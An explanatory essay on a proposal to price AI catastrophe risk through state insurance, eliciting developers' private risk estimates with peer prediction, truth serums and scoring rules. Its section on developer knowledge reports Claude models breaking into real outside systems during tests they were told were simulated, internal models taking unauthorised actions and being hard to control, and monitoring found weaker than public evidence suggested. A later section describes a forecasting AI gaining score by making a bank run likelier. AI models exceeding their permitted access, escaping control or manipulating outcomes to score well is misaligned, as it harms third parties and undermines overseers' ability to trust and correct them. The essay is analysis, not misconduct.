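# Peer prediction and truth serums for eliciting AI developers' private estimates of catastrophe risk

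## The proposal to price AI catastrophe risk from developers' own estimates

Peer prediction is a family of methods for getting honest answers that nobody can check. The organiser pays each respondent according to how well their report predicts other people's reports, and so never needs to observe the truth. The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Respondents give an answer and forecast everyone else's answers, and they are rewarded for answers that prove more common than forecast. Most uses of peer prediction have been modest, such as surveys and grading coursework. In 2024 Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed a much larger use, in which a government would insure AI developers against catastrophes too big for private insurers. It would charge each developer according to its risk, which it would estimate by questioning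 the developers themselves alongside outside experts.

### Why liability fails for very large harms

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it causes. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a firm less than it should, because a court can take only what the firm has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set this out formally. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they would lose everything either way. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than its assets.

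In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care that costs x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause a loss L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and if its assets are small enough, it spends nothing.

An imaginary AI developer is worth $20 billion, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. A safety measure costing $300 million would halve the risk. This would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million but the developer's by only $100 million, so a developer that cares only about money would skip it.

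A premium charged in advance changes the developer's calculation. A fair premium, at which the insurer breaks even on average, equals the probability of the loss times its size, so a 1% risk of a $100 billion loss carries a $1 billion premium. If the $300 million safety measure lowers the premium to $500 million, the developer saves a net $200 million, whether or not it would survive the disaster. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes this as turning very uncertain costs after the event into very certain costs before it.

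This works only if insurance is compulsory. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on others, and Shavell proved that a risk-neutral injurer in that position never buys cover. The insurer must also be able to tell how risky the firm is. If a careful firm and a careless one pay the same premium, insurance can leave both less careful than they would be without it. Shavell (2005) also examined the other standard remedy, requiring a minimum level of assets, but this stops working once the possible losses exceed any firm's assets.

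Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, took $20 billion as about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. A liability of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, though on their mid-2025 finances it plausibly would have bankrupted many of the startups. Trout concluded that limited assets are not the main distortion of the industry's incentives. The race for market share probably matters more, as does the fact that competitors share the benefits of one firm's safety research. This conclusion seriously weakens the case for ordinary compulsory insurance. It weakens the case for state cover less, because we can infer little about much larger disasters from a $20 billion test. At the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which Trout (2026), in *Healthy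 Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone, every developer is judgment-proof.

No insurer could pay for such a catastrophe either. The whole US property and casualty industry has a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, and it is wary of far smaller AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300 million. The insurer would therefore have to be the state, which already carries the risk because, as Trout points out, no government can credibly promise to refuse disaster relief or a bailout. A payout would be meaningless after a disaster that killed everyone, so for that risk the premium works purely as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others.

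### How the scheme would work

Trout's 2024 proposals have two layers. For catastrophes that private insurers can still cover, Trout recommends that the developer alone be liable, regardless of fault and up to a cap, and be required to carry insurance. The state scheme covers catastrophes too large for private insurers.

Under the state scheme, any developer whose training run exceeds a set amount of computing power must take out government insurance and pay an indemnity fee for each such run. A government agency sets a monetary cost for each kind of disaster. It also regularly surveys experts and the insured developers on how likely the disasters are, and scores their answers with the Bayesian truth serum so that honest and careful respondents earn more.

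In the simplest version, the agency then multiplies each disaster's probability by its cost and adds up the results. If the survey's estimates are 1% for a $100 billion disaster and 0.1% for a $2 trillion one, the fee is $1 billion plus $2 billion. The rarer disaster accounts for two-thirds of the fee, and respondents probably have less evidence about it.

To protect the survey, the scheme fines developers that coordinate their answers. It also bans polling the experts beforehand, because a developer that knew the experts' answers could fit its own to them.

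Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing. Under this matching rule, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If two developers give $1 million each, the project receives $4 million, half of it public money, whereas a single developer's $2 million gets no match. The rule therefore favours research that several competitors want, which each would prefer the others to pay for.

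### Why ask the developers at all

Trout thinks a government should try to make its own estimates from inspections and forecasts, but would not rely on them. One reason is the cost of hiring people able to judge the most advanced models, most of whom already work for developers. Another is that inspectors see what they know to ask for, while people asked to estimate the chance of disaster can draw on everything they know, including worries that nobody has written down. The last reason is security, since a developer can share a probability without sharing the trade secrets behind it. Trout also expects the fees to show developers more clearly which risks they must reduce to pay less.

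The history of insurance supports part of Trout's argument. In the 1970s, according to Trout, nuclear insurers put serious incidents at roughly one in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report put them at one in 20,000. The insurers were within the right order of magnitude. But they had their own money at risk, and nuclear insurers send engineers into the plants, so the case is better evidence against trusting official models than against inspections. Cyber insurance is a harder case for Trout's scheme, because insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires that policyholders filled in about themselves and now scan their customers' systems continuously. A defender of the scheme could fairly reply that nobody paid those policyholders to be honest. CSIS nonetheless draws the opposite lesson to Trout's and wants governments to license independent bodies to verify AI systems.

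Trout also suspects a winner's curse in the industry, where the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A payment for honesty would elicit such a firm's sincere estimate, but it could still be far too low.

### Where the proposal stands

The scheme has not been put into practice, and its central part, the truth serum, is unsettled. Trout called it a current best guess and advertised for a collaborator trained in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules to lead self-interested people to act as the designer intends. In a 2025–26 research stream at MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, Trout was still looking for a way to forecast AI disasters costing more than about $10 billion. Trout called this the critical challenge in designing a good federal backstop, a government promise to cover losses beyond what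 private parties can bear. The likely candidates were modified forms of peer prediction and of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In December 2025 Trout wrote that such tools might help a government set premiums but that "considerable work remains to make these viable".

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 industry report by a group of 37 that includes staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that only the state can insure some risks. Its precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, nuclear operators together cover about $13 billion more, and the government provides a backstop for both. In return for a similar backstop for AI, the state could demand security measures, transparency and contributions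 to premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models. The report does not discuss the truth serum. Its section on backstops includes no survey of developers and leaves open how to calculate the premium.

Trout and colleagues doubt that a market could supply the risk estimate. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose their money if a specified disaster strikes, so the price of a bond might in principle reveal what they privately believe about the risk. But Trout and colleagues argue that investors know too little about AI companies, and that someone would still have to do the underwriting and auditing. CSIS also favours layered coverage modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, but wants Congress to prepare the backstop now and introduce it in stages, because nobody can calibrate it responsibly without loss data. That seems right for mid-sized losses, though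 there may be no data on the largest losses until it is too late to use them.

Political obstacles to the proposal may be greater than theoretical ones. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts over three rounds in January and February 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. The experts thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. They also placed mandatory audits, the obvious alternative to Trout's survey, among the least promising options.

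### Signals, beliefs and equilibria

A developer has private information when it has evidence about risk that the government and other firms lack. That evidence, such as a warning sign in internal tests, is its signal. Its prior is the probability it gave to catastrophe before taking the signal into account, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards.

Suppose that one model in a hundred is dangerous and will cause a $100 billion disaster, and that tests find a warning sign in 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones will show the sign. A developer that sees the sign should therefore move from a prior of 1% to a posterior of 8 in 107, about 7.5%. A developer that sees no sign should drop to 2 in 893, about 0.2%. Their fair premiums are about $7.5 billion and $220 million. A government that knows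 only the prior would charge both of them $1 billion.

A developer's signal also helps predict what others will find. If a rival's model is dangerous whenever the first one is, and the rival runs the same tests separately, the first developer's warning sign raises the chance that the rival sees one too, from about 11% to about 15%. Peer prediction depends on this link. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, notes that when the scoring has no connection with a respondent's own signal, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one. The standard results also assume a common prior, meaning that respondents would hold the same probabilities if they had the same evidence.

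An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Some rules provide a stronger guarantee that honesty is best whatever other people do. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them, however the others bid.

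Under peer prediction and the truth serum, honesty pays each respondent best if the others are honest too. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but there are others. In an uninformative equilibrium, every respondent might report "low risk" regardless of the evidence, and a lone developer that reported its warning sign would gain nothing by it. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that such equilibria can pay at least as well as the honest one. Developers would have a further reason to prefer the "low risk" equilibrium, because low reports also mean low fees.

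Trout's scheme therefore has to withstand underreporting and collusion, and it has to work without observed outcomes. Each tenth of a percentage point off the estimated probability of a $100 billion disaster saves a developer $100 million, so the reward for honesty has to exceed the savings from underreporting unless the agency leaves a firm's own report out of its fee calculation. Collusion is easier for a handful of large developers than for a thousand strangers answering a survey. The disaster may never happen, and one large enough to show which developers were right might leave nobody to pay them.

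## What developers know about their own risk

Under Trout's scheme, developers report a probability of catastrophe, which is meant to reflect everything they privately know. Much of what they know consists of facts, such as test results, security weaknesses, incidents, unreleased models and plans for the next training run. Their staff also interpret those facts, concluding, for instance, that a certain score means a model can do a researcher's job. But a company can have many facts without anyone there having estimated the probability of a disaster of a stated size.

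### Facts inside the company

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed its staff, which includes data on each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. The forecasts matter most for Trout's scheme, which charges a fee for each training run and so needs an estimate for a model that may not exist yet.

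Outsiders may not even know that a model exists. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described Model 2, which Anthropic staff were using heavily for coding and data generation but the company did not plan to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. An employee who knew both results could reasonably interpret them as a small advance or a large one.

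A company can also be unaware of incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four times that its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

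No outsider could have run that search. But a government that had surveyed Anthropic in the spring, and paid it well for honesty, would have received a sincere answer that took no account of the January break-in. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, points to a similar case, an eleven-month gap in an automatic safety filter that Anthropic did not notice at the time.

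### Evidence that insiders know more

Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own risks has a public and a private version, and METR has read both. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part on misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from the private version. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that private facts can change an informed reader's mind, though here they changed the reviewers' view of one safeguard. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough.

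METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports eleven weeks of work and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This supports Trout's point that people can share an estimate even when security keeps them from sharing the reasons for it. However, the estimate was mainly about the speed of research, and it came from an outside evaluator rather than the company.

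The public and private versions also differed on that speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference is tiny, but a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic left the caveat about a higher figure out of its public version when no premium depended on it. A developer that stood to save hundreds of millions of dollars would have a much stronger reason to omit such a caveat.

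*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The article shows that serious doubts exist at both companies, but not how common they are, because people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff. No one it quotes gives a probability. An employee might also oppose a release because they fear a wave of ordinary hacking, without expecting a $100 billion disaster.

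Two months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed. If they are right, public statements understate how worried some insiders are, and Trout's payments for honesty could reveal the difference.

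### What developers have published

Anthropic's formal risk assessments state their conclusions in words. The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), followed by a February 2026 report that METR (2026) reviewed, the *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) in April, and the *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) in August. OpenAI has instead announced a capability level. In August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. By September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the company's "critical" threshold, according to *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026).

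Executives sometimes give numerical estimates of the risk from AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

| Date | Who | Number or rating | Event | Models or period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None stated |
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues | "Very low, but not fully negligible" | A model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe | Anthropic models in use in summer 2025 |
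| February 2026 | Anthropic, as reviewed by METR | "Very low" | Catastrophe from a model automating research in any field | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | "Very low", but higher than for earlier models | Significant harm caused by misalignment | Claude Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | "Low" | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Mythos 5 and Model 2, as of 15 July 2026 |
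| September 2026 | OpenAI, as reported by Axios | "Critical" | None: a level of cybersecurity capability | Astra |

The first two rows come from the same company about a month apart. They don't contradict each other, because Amodei was talking about the whole future of AI, whereas Bowman and colleagues were assessing the models Anthropic had in use that summer. A government couldn't use either one to estimate the risk of one company's next training run.

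Even similar-looking ratings can cover different events. An earlier Anthropic assessment, which rated the risk "very low but not negligible", included harm from models making innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the August 2026 report excludes such mistakes. An insurer would presumably have to pay for a catastrophe whether or not an innocent mistake caused it.

The ratings also don't separate the size of the risk from the company's certainty about it. Mowshowitz recounts that the argument in the August report led to a rating of "very low", which Anthropic then raised to "low" because it had become less certain.

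The structure of that report is close to what an insurer needs, though. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = p × h × u

Here p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. But Anthropic describes the factors in words. It calls severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take this to mean that p is 0.1% and u is 20%, while another might choose 5% and 50%. If h is $100 billion, the first reader's expected loss is $20 million and the second's is $2.5 billion.

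### Whether a company has a single belief

A questionnaire sent to Anthropic or OpenAI assumes that the company has a single estimate to report, but its staff may have several. Some of the insiders in Mills think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the strongest models, while others think companies should stop training new ones. Insiders also disagree about who is worried. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, but a researcher named Marks told Fortune (2026) that concern rises with seniority. Both could be right if the most worried senior people are researchers and not executives.

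Suppose a developer has nine senior staff who know the test results. Five put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1%, three put it at 1%, and one puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, which gives a fair premium of $100 million. The mean is about 2.6%, for a premium of $2.6 billion. The company could report either number without lying, and it would have an obvious reason to prefer the median.

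The agency could fix the rule in advance, or it could question individuals. It would do better to draw their names at random from everyone with access to the relevant tests, because a company that chose them could pick optimists. Employees who own shares would still have an outside stake, meaning something to gain or lose from their answers apart from the payment for honesty.

Individuals may not have well-formed estimates either. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. (A forecaster is calibrated if the things they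 call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.) Paying people for honest answers might make them think harder, but their estimates would still be limited by what they know.

### How much of the uncertainty everyone shares

Developers probably know far more than outsiders about their models but only slightly more about the chance of catastrophe. Nobody, even with access to a developer's files, has a well-tested theory of when a capable model becomes dangerous. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at concealment than it believes and that dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to put it together. In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk was "very low" but did not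 think Anthropic's evidence had shown this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

The earlier example of a warning sign, which took a developer from 1% to about 7.5%, can make this argument precise. It assumed that the sign was far more common in dangerous models than in safe ones. But perhaps nobody really knows what the sign means, and the best available guess is that it appears in 12% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The posterior is then

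(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 1.2%

The developer has the same secret as before, but its fair premium rises only from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, so a government that ignored the secret would lose little.

Research speed is one of the few areas where we can compare the effect of private data with the effect of interpretation. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, so the choice of method mattered more than the extra private data. But an outsider's forecast could be far off. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose forecast Mowshowitz cites, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

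The argument is therefore strong for the probability of catastrophe and weaker for the steps that lead there. Insiders can find out whether monitoring works, how often models break out of tests and how well the company guards its models, all of which affect the risk. Nobody has observed what a powerful misaligned model would then do to the world.

### Wording a question that developers could answer

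"How likely is your next model to cause a catastrophe?" is not a question that two people could be sure of answering in the same sense. A better one might read:

*What is the probability that, in 2027, an incident begins that causes at least $100 billion of damage and lost output worldwide within twelve months, and in which Model X carries out or supplies a step that the incident depended on? Count stolen and modified copies and copies used only inside the company. Assume that the company follows the attached plan for safeguards and release.*

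The event is any incident that meets the test, whether it starts with a criminal, a misaligned model or an honest mistake. The agency could ask about each cause separately, since estimating each one takes different evidence. Incidents involving internal copies of a model have to count because, as Fortune reports, models under internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI have already taken unauthorised actions in the real world.

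Someone who mainly fears a $2 trillion disaster would give the same answer to this question as someone who mainly fears a $100 billion one, although the developer should pay 20 times as much for the first risk. The agency should therefore ask about several bands of losses, and decide beforehand how to value deaths.

Leaving the period out of a question can change the answer about tenfold, because a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 9.6% over a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰). One-year questions also miss harm that comes after the year ends. Bowman and colleagues were concerned with actions that contribute to *later* catastrophes, and a model might plant a hidden weakness in 2027 that causes no damage until 2030. To cover this, the agency would need a second question about harm by some later date from what the model did in 2027.

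The causal role is the hardest part to word. The question above is about what Model X did in the actual incident, whatever other models could have done. If the test were instead whether the disaster would have happened without Model X, a developer could escape responsibility because a rival's model would have worked too. Suppose criminals use Model X to shut down a payment system, and a rival's model would have served them equally well. That test would clear Model X, and it would have cleared the rival's model if the criminals had used that one, so neither company would owe a premium for this kind of attack.

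Even a well-worded question leaves respondents to combine what they know with what nobody knows, so it helps to split the question into parts. For disasters that begin with a misaligned model, a developer might put the chance that Model X makes a serious unauthorised attempt during the year at 10%, the chance that monitoring misses it at 20%, and the chance that a missed attempt leads to a $100 billion loss at 0.5%. The product is 0.01%, which gives a premium of $10 million.

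If internal tests show that monitoring would miss 80% of attempts, the premium rises to $40 million. The government would want this private information. But well-informed people could put the last factor anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, which on the original figures would put the premium between $1 million and $100 million. The developer knows more than outsiders about the first two factors, and tests and logs can eventually show how accurate its estimates were. For the last factor, there may never be an outcome to compare with the forecast.

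## Scoring forecasts against outcomes, and why catastrophe defeats it

Proper scoring rules are a well-understood way to pay for honest forecasts of events that will soon either happen or not. Each is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by stating the probability they actually believe. Glenn Brier published the best-known one in 1950, for weather forecasts. If such a rule worked for AI catastrophes, the government would not need peer prediction.

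### How the rules work

Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and r the probability they report. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule pays S(r, x), so the forecaster expects

p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0)

The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

Some natural scoring formulas don't make honest reporting the best strategy. The linear rule pays in proportion to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports r expects a payment proportional to 0.2r + 0.8(1 − r), or 0.8 − 0.6r, and so does best by reporting zero. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists the linear rule among improper rules still in common use.

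The quadratic rule, which is Brier's, pays 1 − (r − x)². The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when r = p.

The logarithmic rule pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope is

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r))

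The slope is positive while r is below p and negative once r is above it, so the score peaks at r = p.

Suppose an employee at an AI company thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will release a new model before July. An agency offers to pay the employee up to $1,000 for a forecast, using the quadratic rule to set the payment.

| Report | Pay if it happens | Pay if it doesn't | Expected pay | Expected logarithmic score |
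|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $800 | Minus infinity |
| 5% | $97.50 | $997.50 | $817.50 | −0.640 |
| 20% | $360 | $960 | $840 | −0.500 |
| 50% | $750 | $750 | $750 | −0.693 |

Reporting 5% instead of 20% costs the employee $22.50 on average, which is $1,000 times the square of the 0.15 error.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting honestly, whatever anyone else reports. For that reason, Lehmann (2025) considers these rules superior whenever the truth is available, in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways to elicit beliefs that nobody can check. The rules assume that the forecaster is risk-neutral and has no outside stake in the report. A risk-averse employee, for example, might report 50% to guarantee a payment of $750.

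### The event is too rare

A developer believes that its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, but reports 0.1%. Under the quadratic rule, this understatement lowers its score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, on average. If a perfect score is worth $1 million, the developer loses $81, while the fair premium for insuring against a $100 billion disaster falls by $900 million.

A year without a catastrophe would also provide almost no evidence about which estimate was better. The chance of such a year is 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99.9% if the risk is 0.1%. It would take about 330 such years in a row to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

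Earthquake forecasters have the same problem even though they have far more data. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared two forecasts for 10,000 combinations of place, time and magnitude. One gave each combination a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gave a third of that. They could confidently prefer the higher forecast only if more than 12 earthquakes occurred, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. If 0.1% is correct, the expected number is 10, and the chance of more than 12 is only about 21%. Five AI developers making one forecast a year each would need 2,000 years to produce 10,000 forecasts.

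The choice of scoring rule matters more for rare events than for common ones. Serafini and colleagues point out that, because the quadratic rule depends on the absolute size of an error, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast above twice the true probability. If the true risk is 1%, a developer that reports zero can expect a better score than one that reports 2.1%, although the second answer is much more useful to a government setting premiums. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic rule for this reason and because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. At $1 million per unit of score, reporting 0.1% instead of 1% costs a developer about $14,000 on average. That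 is still a small amount for a developer, and imposing it requires collecting $6.9 million if the catastrophe happens.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes an asymmetric scoring rule for earthquakes. The forecaster scores 1 − r, plus a penalty of ln r if an earthquake happens. The expected score is p ln r + 1 − r, which again peaks at r = p. In a year without an earthquake, the score is r below the maximum of 1, and this loss is much like an insurance premium. But reporting 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the expected score by almost the same amount as under the logarithmic rule, so the asymmetry does little to strengthen the incentive to report honestly.

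People may respond to scoring more than these sums suggest. Lehmann reviews a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which scored forecasters predicted low-probability events more accurately than people who were simply asked. This suggests that scoring may encourage effort, but it doesn't show what someone would report with $900 million at stake.

### The outcome comes too late

Forecasts about delayed harm might take a decade to settle. A developer that discounts future money at 10% a year would value an $81 loss in ten years at about $31 today, while the premium saving would arrive immediately. Delay alone doesn't make dishonesty profitable, because discounting every score by the same factor doesn't change which report is best. But it weakens an already weak incentive, and the employee who made the forecast may have left the company by the time anyone scores it.

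Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, but only if they find out about them. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that resolved first. The next group will resolve in 2030. Karger and colleagues worry that by the time the most useful questions resolve, it may be too late to act on the answers.

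### The forecast changes the outcome

Governments want risk estimates so that they can act on them, but their actions can make a useful forecast look wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise, which leads to social distancing, which keeps cases down.

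An AI developer could face the same problem. Suppose it believes the risk is 5% under its current plan and 0.5% with extra safeguards, and a regulator requires the safeguards whenever the reported risk is above 2%. Any report above 2% lowers the risk to 0.5%, and any other report leaves it at 5%, so no report can be accurate. Under the quadratic rule, the developer expects the best score from reporting just over 2%, which is enough to trigger the safeguards but matches neither of its beliefs.

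Even when an accurate forecast exists, a different one may have a higher expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this can happen under every strictly proper rule. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. But if we apply the quadratic rule to the example's formula, the highest expected score comes from predicting a run with certainty, which makes a run 94.6% likely. Near-certain events are easier to score well on, so the forecaster gains by making a run more likely. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed rules that avoid it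 in a model with audits. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as they like to an accurate one. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, which is a drawback for an agency that wants probabilities for several bands of losses at once.

One response is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the risk with the safeguards and the risk without them. The sample question about Model X does this by telling respondents to assume a particular plan for safeguards and release. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of plan, each conditional forecast has a correct answer. However, Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules generally still fail to elicit it, because only the chosen plan produces an outcome and the forecaster can influence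 which plan is chosen. One of their solutions gives the forecaster a share in the decision-maker's gains and losses, but a judgment-proof developer can't take on a full share of society's losses.

### The firm does not survive to be scored

The problems so far leave a proper rule weak or distorted. Ruin turns it into a reward for saying that there is no risk at all. Suppose the catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, so that it would neither collect a good score nor pay for a bad one. Its score then counts only if no catastrophe happens, and its expected score is

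(1 − p)(1 − r²) under the quadratic rule

(1 − p) ln(1 − r) under the logarithmic rule

Both expressions are largest at r = 0 for every p below 1, so a developer should report zero whether it believes the risk is 0.1% or 50%. This holds even if the developer isn't trying to lower its premium, because zero is the most accurate forecast for the only case in which anyone will score it.

Lehmann makes the same point using the example of a manager who wants to know the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. An employee who gets paid for accuracy at the end of the quarter has a strong incentive to answer zero, because the firm won't pay for a correct forecast if it is bankrupt. Lehmann extends the argument to experts on global catastrophes.

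This is an extreme case of a general result that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe. If a score counts with weight a when the event happens and weight b when it doesn't, the best report under a proper rule is

r = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

If a is zero, the developer reports zero. If the developer thinks its score has a one-in-five chance of still mattering after a catastrophe, then a is 0.2 and b is 1, and it reports a 1% belief as about 0.2%.

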